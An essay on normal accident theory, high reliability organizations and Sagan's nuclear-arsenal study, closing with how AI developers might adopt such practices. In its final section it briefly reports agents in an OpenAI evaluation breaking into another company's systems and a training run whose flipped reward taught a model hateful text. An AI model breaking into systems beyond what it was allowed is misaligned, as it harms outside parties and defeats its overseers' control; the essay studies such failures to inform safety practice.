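# High reliability organizations, normal accidents and AI labs

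## Two views of accidents in hazardous organizations

Two bodies of research in the sociology of organizations deal with technologies that can kill large numbers of people in one accident, such as nuclear power stations, chemical plants and air traffic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some of these technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them, a view known as normal accident theory. At about the same time, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that had run hazardous technologies for long periods with almost no serious failures, which they called high reliability organizations, or HROs. The political scientist Scott Sagan later used the safety record of the US nuclear arsenal to test the two views against each other, which set off a long dispute. Both views now also appear in arguments about how frontier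 labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, should run themselves.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow came to the subject in 1979, when he was asked to write a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania (Perrow 2012, *Getting to Catastrophe*). He had written mostly about power in organizations until then, but he soon decided that something other than power explained this accident.

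The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed the events almost second by second. A reactor of this type has two loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carries heat from the core to the secondary loop, where water turns to steam and drives the turbine. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped, probably because a little water had leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a purifying unit. This had happened at the plant at least twice before. The turbine shut down. The primary water could no longer shed its heat, so it grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Up to this point the machinery was working as designed. But radioactive decay in the fuel still produced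 about 6 percent as much heat as fission had, so the core still needed cooling.

By then other things had gone wrong that the operators had not noticed. Emergency pumps had started in order to feed the secondary loop, but closed valves blocked both of their lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and the operator missed the other. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open. A panel light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of what the system held.

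The operators might still have saved the core if they had known how much water was in it, but they had no instrument to measure this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that nobody had seen a need for one because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The crew relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary loop that normally holds a cushion of steam. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there therefore rose while the core was losing water. The crew had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill up, because the pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. So when two large emergency pumps started automatically, pouring in about 1,000 gallons a minute, the operators shut one off and cut the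 other to less than a tenth of that.

About 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." At 6:22 a.m. someone finally closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Perrow credits the insight of someone who had just arrived, but the Commission could not determine what led to the valve being closed. Witnesses variously attributed it to an engineer's question over the telephone, a supervisor from the next shift, and operators who had run out of other ideas. Over half of the core melted. The containment building held, and the NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

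In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, Perrow counts four failures. Ohio University's *Book Review* of the 1984 book lists them as the stopped pumps, the blocked emergency lines, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Perrow argues that the crew could easily have handled any of these alone, and that three of the four had happened before, but that the crew could not cope with the way they combined.

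The Commission's account does not fully fit this reading. It found that the blocked emergency lines distracted the crew but had no significant effect on the outcome. It also found that the operators had evidence of the open relief valve that they could have used. The temperature in the pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and a written procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The operators discounted the reading because the valve had been leaking slightly for some time and the pipe usually ran hot. Perrow would say that they behaved as people do in such a system, forming a tentative picture of what is wrong, forgetting that it was tentative, and then treating whatever contradicts it as one more puzzle.

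### Complexity, coupling and the trouble with safeguards

Perrow used the terms "system accident" and "normal accident" for an accident in which several failures, often small, interact in a way that nobody expected and that operators cannot understand in time. He called these accidents normal because the nature of the system makes them possible, even if they rarely happen.

Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand. It grows when unrelated parts sit close together, when one component serves several subsystems, when processes feed back on one another, and when operators have to infer the state of the machine from indirect measurements. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel, but a fault in the heat exchanger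 then upsets both stages at once, and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system "linear". On an assembly line, for example, a breakdown halfway along does not interact in a surprising way with a breakdown near the end. Even very complex systems are mostly linear. Ohio University's reviewer puts the share of linear interactions at perhaps 90 percent in complex systems and 99 percent in linear ones, which makes the share that can surprise people ten times larger in complex systems.

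Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so trouble in one spreads quickly to others. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method works, and the only substitutes or buffers are those the designers planned. Loosely coupled systems let people improvise.

Perrow set the two properties against each other in a chart, with one kind of system in each corner:

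| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

People can understand a dam failure as it happens, but they cannot stop it. Surprises are common in a university, but another teacher can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Only the systems in the top right corner of the chart produce failures that people cannot understand and have no time to correct.

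The theory covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. When Perrow wrote, US nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that about a tenth described accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them minor. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* as system accidents, and attributed them instead to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. He put much of the blame for ordinary accidents on production pressure, the push to deliver on time and ahead of rivals, and on investigations that blame the operator rather than the design. He claimed that system accidents would still happen even if all these problems were fixed.

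Three Mile Island is awkward evidence for normal accident theory. Perrow later defined a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, and by his own account the company running the plant had not tried very hard. He argued that an accident would have happened eventually even if the company had. That may well be right, but one badly managed plant cannot establish what would have happened under better management.

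Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which means adding backup parts, people or checks meant to work when the first one fails. Perrow thought this could make matters worse, because each safeguard is another part that can fail and adds connections through which other failures can spread. His example was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, which used molten sodium as its coolant. A safety committee insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet as a protective device, and they never appeared on the blueprints. The flowing sodium tore one loose and carried it to a spot where it blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure and not a system accident, but it shows how a safeguard can cause an accident. The misleading light at Three Mile Island is another example, since Perrow describes the fourth failure there as that of a newly installed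 safety device. These cases do not show that safeguards do harm on balance, and Perrow accepted that backup systems made nuclear plants safer. He objected to the belief that engineers can keep adding them until the risk is gone.

Perrow also did not think better management could solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system, someone at the top must decide quickly and everyone else must follow, since there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment must be free to think and act, since only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organization could be both centralized and decentralized, so a nuclear plant, which is both complex and tightly coupled, would be badly run either way.

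Since effort cannot, in his view, remove the risk of a system accident, his policy advice depends on how bad the worst accident could be and what it would cost to do without the technology. He would abandon technologies with high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives, and he included nuclear power and nuclear weapons among them. He would restrict DNA research and some marine transport, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. In 1984 he also expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl happened two years later. By his own classification, though, Chernobyl was a management failure, which is not the kind of accident his theory sets out to explain.

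### The Berkeley project

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin observed organizations where accidents were not happening, whereas Perrow had worked from the records of accidents. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, describes the three as struck by the paradox that some organizations with very dangerous technology were doing far better than expected. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them.

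The researchers chose three organizations: the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the peacetime flight operations of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. Later they added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organizations found they faced much the same problems. After that, the researchers mostly watched and talked to people at work. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, says questionnaires were of little use because writing one requires already knowing roughly what is going on.

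They chose these cases for their success and did not intend them as a sample. That suits a study of how reliable operation works from the inside, but it is a poor way to find out what causes reliability, since a careless organization might share many of the same habits. Roberts concedes that most research on high reliability still selects its cases by their results.

The group judged reliability by relative measures rather than absolute safety. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) gives the examples of collisions per movement and outages per hour of service. An organization counted as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically on many occasions but had not.

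A clean record can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. A hypothetical carrier that made 10,000 landings without an accident could still have a true rate as high as one accident in about 3,300 landings. This is only a rough guide, because landings are not independent trials. Air traffic control's record is less troubling for Perrow than the others, because he placed the airways near the middle of his chart and held that separation rules and narrow air routes had loosened the system's coupling. The carriers and the nuclear plant look more like the systems he had in mind.

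The researchers' observations on aircraft carriers bear directly on Perrow's dilemma about central control. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, a 1991 article by La Porte and Paula Consolini, described three patterns of authority that the same people moved between. In routine periods, orders come down through the ranks and written procedures cover nearly everything. When aircraft are landing and taking off in quick succession, decisions move to whoever has the skill and the clearest view of the problem, whatever their rank. Senior officers watch, and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. A junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop the landings without asking anyone. In an emergency such as a fire, everyone goes to duties that the crew has assigned in advance and rehearsed many times, and the crew returns to the normal chain of command when the pressure drops.

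So an organization can be centralized at some times and decentralized at others, though I think this conclusion needs one qualification.

The switch depends on people knowing which situation they are in, and rehearsed duties help only in emergencies someone has foreseen. At Three Mile Island, the crew took more than two hours to work out what kind of emergency they had.

Dekker and colleagues list other habits that the Berkeley group reported. People trained continuously, and their jobs overlapped so that one person could catch another's mistake. The organizations rewarded people for reporting errors instead of blaming them. Managers were slow to adopt new technology, and some units kept using old equipment alongside the new and could carry on without electricity. Roberts matched several of these habits to Perrow's two properties, treating training, separate functions and direct sources of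 information as ways to counter complexity, and redundancy and bargaining as ways to counter tight coupling. The two schools therefore give nearly opposite advice on redundancy.

La Porte and Consolini were careful about what they had found. They offered their cases as anomalous data, which existing theory had trouble explaining, and did not claim to refute Perrow. La Porte regarded the work as a follow-up to his. They also reported the conditions under which these organizations operated, and the conditions are demanding:

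- The staff had nearly complete technical knowledge of the systems they ran.
- Everyone from the top down agreed on the goals, and on what counted as failure.
- Outsiders watched closely and would punish a lapse. Bourrier treats this as part of the definition: society has to impose the norm of failure-free operation.
- Money and people were ample enough to pay for training, backups and spare capacity.

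The organizations also had time to improve, and Roberts stresses that all of them took many years to reach the performance the researchers saw. Federal regulation of US aviation, for example, dates from 1926, and in the 1930s controllers still tracked aircraft by pushing boat-shaped weights across a map, with no direct radio link to the pilots. The organizations could not rely on ordinary trial and error, because the first error might leave them no chance to try again.

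### Five principles, and advice for everyone

The early studies described structures and conditions. In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) looked instead at what people in these organizations do from moment to moment to keep small errors from growing. They argued that people do this through "collective mindfulness", a shared alertness to detail combined with the ability to act on it, which they divided into five processes.

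*Preoccupation with failure* means treating any lapse or near miss (an event that could have become a serious accident but did not) as information about the health of the whole system. A sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool, which a jet engine could have sucked in. All the aircraft were grounded as a result, and the sailor received a commendation for reporting the loss. *Reluctance to simplify* means distrusting the first neat explanation. Organizations work at this by rotating people through jobs, cross-checking one another's conclusions and hiring people with unusual backgrounds.

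*Sensitivity to operations* is the effort to keep a current, shared picture of what is happening. Carriers in the 1980s used twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones, and a second crew member watched many one-person tasks. *Commitment to resilience* is the capacity to contain errors that prevention has missed. People with relevant knowledge often formed an informal group around a problem and dispersed once they had dealt with it. The fifth process, *underspecification of structures*, generalizes the shift of authority on the carrier deck, so that the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it *deference to expertise*.

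Weick and colleagues argued that these processes counter the dangers Perrow described, because alert people understand more of a complex system and can interrupt a tightly coupled one. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of organizations that were chosen because they had succeeded.

The founders of the Berkeley project did not set out to advise anyone. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there," Rochlin wrote, as quoted by Bourrier. La Porte warned in 1996 that the traits they had found were not yet ready to be simply applied elsewhere, and might be necessary but not sufficient. By contrast, Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) presented the five processes as principles for business in general. Its opening examples of organizations that might have done better by following them include Intel, Coca-Cola and the spinach growers of the Salinas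 Valley.

Their main case in the opening chapter is a planned burn of 300 acres that a crew lit in New Mexico in May 2000. The fire escaped, destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage. Weick and Sutcliffe find a missed warning at nearly every step. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. The man in charge had rated the burn's difficulty on a scale that had been posted online by mistake. The correct scale would have shown that the burn was beyond his qualifications. These details are revealing, but the method has a weakness that Perrow had pointed out in accident investigations. Investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, without checking places that had A and B and no accident. Without knowing how many planned burns had similar flaws and went well, readers cannot tell how much the five principles would have helped.

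The advice still spread widely. Hospitals took it up after a 1999 report from the US Institute of Medicine on deaths from preventable errors. Roberts found it disconcerting that "HRO" had become a marketing label. Principles such as rewarding people who report errors are easier to adopt than the conditions that La Porte and Consolini reported. A company cannot simply decide to understand its technology almost completely, or to have a public that will shut it down after one serious failure.

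## Sagan's test on the US nuclear arsenal, and the dispute that followed

Perrow had based his theory on accidents and the Berkeley group had based theirs on successes, so each side had evidence that favored its view. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan looked for a case that could contradict either view. He chose the US nuclear arsenal, which had existed since 1945 without an accidental nuclear explosion.

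Sagan's choice of the nuclear arsenal favored the high reliability side. No accident could be worse than an accidental nuclear war, so leaders had every reason to put safety first. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had plenty of money, and its people lived under military discipline. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on this literature, lists the features that Sagan took from the Berkeley work, including redundancy and learning from near misses. Sagan thought the high reliability theorists took human error seriously. He wrote that they believed "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

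Sagan could not use a clean safety record to decide between the theories, because both were consistent with one. High reliability theorists would expect it because the safeguards work, and Perrow thought system accidents were rare. Sagan therefore searched formerly classified archives for incidents that did not show up in that record. If the high reliability view were right, he should find backups that caught errors and commands that then fixed the cause. Perrow's theory implied that he would find failures that combined in ways nobody had planned for, safeguards that made things worse, and repeated mistakes. Purcell (2004), in a review of *The Limits of Safety*, notes that Sagan used a later nuclear alert, in 1973, to check how much the commands had learned.

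### The bomber over Thule

Sagan summarized his main cases in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz first published in 1995. One case concerned the radars that the United States built in the late 1950s to warn of Soviet missiles, including one at Thule in Greenland. SAC planned to launch its bombers on warning, but if the link to the radar failed, officers could not tell a broken line from the start of an attack. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) therefore put "bomb alarm" sensors at the base, which could report a nuclear explosion by radio. SAC wanted more certainty and a source of warning that it controlled itself, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling over Thule. The plane carried thermonuclear bombs because it was part of the airborne alert force.

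The arrangement was of some use on November 24, 1961, when every line between SAC headquarters and NORAD went dead at once and bomber crews across the country started their engines. The lines were meant to follow independent routes, but all of them ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a B-52 near Thule radioed the base and confirmed that it was still there.

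In January 1968 the plane on this mission caught fire. The essay *command and control*, published by the hi-fi equipment maker PS Audio, traces the fire to rubber cushions that blocked a heating vent. The crew could not put it out, the plane lost power, and they bailed out. The plane hit the ice seven miles from the base, but there was no nuclear explosion. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* adds that the plane was carrying four bombs, that the crash contaminated the area, and that the United States ended airborne alert the next day.

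If the plane had crashed into the radar station instead, the radar link and the bomber's radio would have gone silent together. If a bomb had also detonated, the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion. Officers in the United States would have had several apparently separate signs of an attack, all caused by one crash. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had imagined this. Even after the airborne alert ended, SAC kept plans to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

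Several more things would have had to go wrong for this to start a war, and a detonation was the least likely of them. The case still shows that a safeguard can have a dangerous failure mode that its owners have not noticed. It is harder to say whether the bomber raised or lowered the total risk, given what it did in 1961.

### October 1962

Sagan's other main cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 28, NORAD received word that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating such an attack, at about the time a satellite came into view near Cuba, and the officers in the control room took the simulation for a real attack. They learned of the mistake only after the time of predicted impact had passed without an explosion.

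At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at the start of the crisis. It then fired the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that had just armed its missiles. At Malmstrom in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own, a serious violation of the safety rules. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

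In the best-known incident, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin wrongly signaled that war had begun, and pilots ran to their planes. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

The commands learned little from the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Tampa incidents. Sagan found that senior officers either did not hear of the problems or did not recognize them, and that the procedures did not change. US forces repeated accident-prone operations during the October 1973 alert, when the Arab-Israeli war led to another confrontation with Moscow.

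### Why Sagan sided with Perrow

Perrow's theory dealt mostly with the structure of a technology. Sagan added the politics of the organization that runs it. He argued that some people in a large organization will put output, the size of their unit or their own career ahead of safety. This answered Waltz's argument that states have every incentive to look after their nuclear weapons, because the officers on a missile base may have different incentives from the state.

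The same politics affect redundancy. Organizations add safeguards where the risk calls for them, but also because they must appear to be acting after an accident, or because a new system brings a unit money and independence. SAC wanted to control its own warning at Thule partly for such reasons.

Politics also gets in the way of learning. Senior people have reason to blame an operator because this clears them, and firing someone is usually easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes. On the carriers, by contrast, a sailor who reported a lost tool received a commendation. A disciplined force with a strong shared culture may also come to care too much about its reputation, dismiss outsiders and dissenters, and cover up problems. The Berkeley researchers valued strong cultures, but such a culture could also hide evidence of its failures from visitors.

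Sagan did not think SAC was badly run. In the book's closing passage, reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the country had asked it to ensure that the weapons would always work, even after a devastating attack, and would never go off by accident or without authority. He concluded that the military had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected, and that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety".

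### What redundancy buys

The two schools disagree most directly about backups, and some arithmetic helps here. Suppose an alarm fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If a second alarm is just as good and fails independently, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each alarm's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. This is a common-cause failure. Writing *p* for the failure rate and *c* for the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

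*cp* + [(1 − *c*)*p*]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times worse than the designer thinks.

| Number of alarms | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

The second alarm still makes the system ten times safer, which supports the high reliability side. The third adds almost no further safety. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more, bringing the figure for two alarms to about 1 in 90,000.

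A warning system can also fail by raising a false alarm. If each of two detectors gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and either one can trigger a response, false alarms come about twice as often as with one detector. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms but makes missing a real attack more likely. Adding detectors alone therefore cannot satisfy both halves of the always/never demand.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a well-known case of common-cause failure. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, or O-rings, one to back up the other. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, points out that both seals depended on the weather and failed in the cold. Having a second seal also did harm before the launch by helping to persuade managers that the shuttle would survive if the first one failed.

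Sagan extended the argument to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he asks whether more guards make nuclear plants more secure. Extra guards may introduce shared failures. Each guard may also rely on the others to stay alert, and managers may take bigger risks because they feel protected. A 2007 incident recounted in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* fits the second pattern. An Air Force crew flew a B-52 carrying six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that everyone believed were conventional. Nobody had checked because each person assumed someone else would.

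These mechanisms are real, but the size of their effects is an open question. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Such a simulation shows that an effect can follow from its assumptions, but gives little evidence of how large the effect is at a real plant. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, adds that new security measures can make guards feel less valued, but concludes that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

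### What a clean record can prove

The 3/*n* limit applied to the carriers' record also shows how differently the two sides' evidence should count. A carrier with 16,000 landings and no accident would rule out rates above about 1 in 5,300 landings. When Sagan's book appeared, nuclear arsenals had existed for some 48 years. If each year counts as a trial, their record ruled out only rates above 3/48, or one accident in 16 years. If the true rate had been one accident a century, the chance of 48 years without one would still have been about 62 percent. By 2026 the record covers 81 years, which lowers the limit to about one accident in 27 years.

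Counting weapon-years instead of years does not lower the upper limit on the arsenal's accident risk. An arsenal of 20,000 weapons accumulates 960,000 weapon-years in 48 years, which gives a limit of 1 in 320,000 per weapon per year. Multiplying that by 20,000 weapons gives the same limit for the whole arsenal as before, one accident in 16 years. The record is even weaker evidence if most of the danger falls in a few crises. Two alerts without an accident, such as those of 1962 and 1973, rule out only a risk above 78 percent per alert.

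Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that landings on aircraft carriers have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. They also object to a test that Roberts proposed, under which an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They argue that one can imagine a disaster at almost any second of a hazardous operation, so even an organization with daily accidents might pass. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period of operation.

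A clean record proves little, so much depends on how one interprets the near misses, which both sides can claim as evidence. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that Sagan's cases could show either luck or a robust system. The officer who drove onto the runway in Wisconsin could be an example of luck or of the improvisation that Weick and colleagues called resilience. A disaster would support Perrow's theory, but a near miss can be taken to support either theory, which makes them hard to test.

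In the Tampa incident, no check exposed the false warning before the predicted time of impact. Nobody launched anything in the meantime, which is weak evidence that the safeguards worked. I think the failures to learn are the strongest part of Sagan's case, because high reliability theorists expected such organizations to study their near misses, and at Malmstrom someone falsified the record of one. But his method shares a weakness with the Berkeley group's. He looked for frightening incidents, and his cases don't show how many errors the same commands caught and corrected.

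### The 1994 exchange

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a special issue on the dispute in 1994. Bourrier reports that La Porte, in his reply to Sagan, "A Strawman Speaks Up", rejected the idea that the two bodies of work competed at all. Perrow did not accept that the Berkeley research was an offshoot of his theory. In a review quoted by Princeton University Press, he wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity".

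La Porte had a point about the framing. Sagan called one theory optimistic and the other pessimistic, and he was the first to present them as contradictory on crucial points. But the disagreement was older than his work. Roberts complained in 1988 that Perrow looked at organizations like an engineer, and the group had argued against Perrow in its early papers.

Perrow also suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or losing their objectivity by growing too close to the people they studied. Bourrier's longer history, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), reports that La Porte had been a Marine Corps attack pilot. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time, each watching from a different part of the ship to reduce individual bias. They typed up their notes every few hours when the work allowed. Using several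 observers was a reasonable precaution against one person's bias, but it would not correct a sympathy they all shared. Bourrier also finds that the group published little about its methods, which makes the charge hard to settle.

The high reliability side could answer that Perrow and Sagan worked from documents, many of them written after something had gone wrong. Such records contain little about ordinary days. But uncovering the altered evidence at Malmstrom required archives, because a visiting researcher would have had little chance of seeing it.

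Haavik finds that the core positions in the dispute have remained remarkably stable over the years, and complains that debates of this kind tend to stall early.

### Objections to both sides

Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues think both camps misjudged the systems they argued about. They agree with Perrow that air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, and add that its designers divided the sky into sectors and limited the handoffs between them. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. If the Berkeley group's systems were loosely coupled, their good records do not contradict Perrow, and Dulac and colleagues say those records seem to support him.

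By La Porte and Consolini's own account, these systems were also well understood, so they were not complex in Perrow's sense. Dulac and colleagues contrast them with the space shuttle, which had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of which had backups. The shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

Even the junior sailor's power to stop a landing looks less general to Leveson and colleagues. They point out that stopping a landing at sea can only make the system safer, since a plane that breaks off its approach over open water is unlikely to hit anything. At a busy airport, the same decision can send a plane toward another one taking off from a crossing runway, so someone has to see the whole system to know which action is safe.

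Their most basic objection is that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that produces on schedule for years while poisoning its neighbors is reliable but unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded, as engineers knew they would, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. A backup computer running the same software would have shut them off too.

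Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow just as strongly. They object that he sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, although two reactors can have very different designs. He also admitted that he might have inferred an industry's place on his chart partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues add that he placed nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner of the chart, yet none had detonated by accident in over 60 years. That record is too short to prove much, but the low accident rate of commercial aircraft, which they also cite, is based on far more trials.

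They also reject Perrow's pessimism about remedies. He was right that redundancy adds complexity, but they rank it among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove needless connections between parts, or shape plugs so that nobody can wire them wrongly. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. Such designs often make a system less efficient, which is one reason organizations do not always choose them. Sagan gave similar advice on nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, where he urged the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, store weapon components apart from the missiles and bombers, and put civilians in charge of the warheads. A country that did so would be less able to retaliate immediately.

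The high reliability researchers had answers to some of these criticisms. Rochlin had already written in 1993 that the label was unfortunate because it suggested an absolute standard, while the group used a relative one. He would have preferred "reliability-seeking". The group never meant "reliability" in the engineer's sense of component reliability, so part of the complaint is about terminology. The two sides are also closer on authority than they appear. In Haavik's summary, high reliability organizations design the premises for decisions centrally so that people on the spot can decide for themselves. Leveson and colleagues similarly want safe procedures worked out for the whole system and then taught to operators.

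Their claim about loose coupling also has a gap, because their list of the Berkeley group's cases (carriers, air traffic control, the electricity grid and firefighting teams) leaves out Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant that the group added later. A nuclear plant is the hardest of these cases to call simple or loosely coupled. But Diablo Canyon's two reactors had started commercial operation only in 1985 and 1986, so when the Berkeley group studied the plant, its record was far too short to show that good management had made accidents rarer than Perrow's theory predicts.

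## The case for AI developers adopting high reliability practices

People who want AI developers to work like high reliability organizations can make their case without showing that Perrow was wrong. They need to show only that some habits make serious accidents rarer or smaller, and that an AI company could adopt them. Their case therefore depends heavily on what happened when other organizations tried to copy the ones the Berkeley group studied.

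### From users of AI to its developers

An early version of the argument concerned organizations that use AI. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that in high-risk applications, the people and the AI system together must function as a high reliability organization. The US Navy set a precedent with its cruisers that carry the highly automated Aegis defense system. It adopted high reliability practices on them after one, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed everyone aboard.

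Dietterich wanted AI systems to watch for anomalies and near misses, to combine diverse models so that one model's error does less damage, and to send each problem to the person best able to handle it. He also thought nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot become highly reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition helped South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. A police force could cope with that error rate if it had time to check every alarm, but not if the alarm came from the body camera of an officer facing someone who may be armed.

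Dietterich's most ambitious idea was that AI should monitor the people it works with for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. This would require a trustworthy AI, and a developer cannot assume that a model it is still testing is trustworthy. OpenAI found this in July 2026, when agents in one of its evaluations broke into another company's systems.

By 2023, writers on catastrophic risk were applying the argument to AI developers. Nuclear engineers work from well-established physics and test their components rigorously, and they still have accidents. AI developers have no comparable theory of why their models behave as they do, and they often discover what a model can do only after training it. They should therefore expect unforeseen failures and organize to catch them while they are small. Some failures would also be hard to reverse. For example, if someone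 steals a model's weights (the numbers that define it), the developer cannot get every copy back.

OpenAI researchers described one such failure in 2019. They were training a language model to write uplifting text when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped the training because the researchers were asleep. They later suggested letting anyone who rated the model's outputs stop a training run, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line.

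### The five principles in a lab

Turning the five principles into lab procedures takes some guesswork. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the best guide to what developers have promised so far. It examines the policies that 12 companies have published on managing catastrophic risks.

*Deference to expertise* applies to who may pause a training run. The equivalent of letting a sailor stop a landing would be letting any engineer, evaluator or contractor who sees something wrong pause a run, without asking a manager and without being penalized for a false alarm. Idle computers are expensive, but developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the latest one. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and should require the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for the schedule.

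The published frameworks deal mostly with decisions near the top of the company. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final say or a veto. The Anthropic policy they scored had a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve training and deployment decisions. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can decide without it. Neither arrangement would have helped on the night the reward was reversed.

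A pause of months is harder than one of hours because staff need to know what they will work on in the meantime. Unless they do, fear of layoffs will become a reason to restart. Researchers who disagree can also take their knowledge to a rival. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published its reasons at length.

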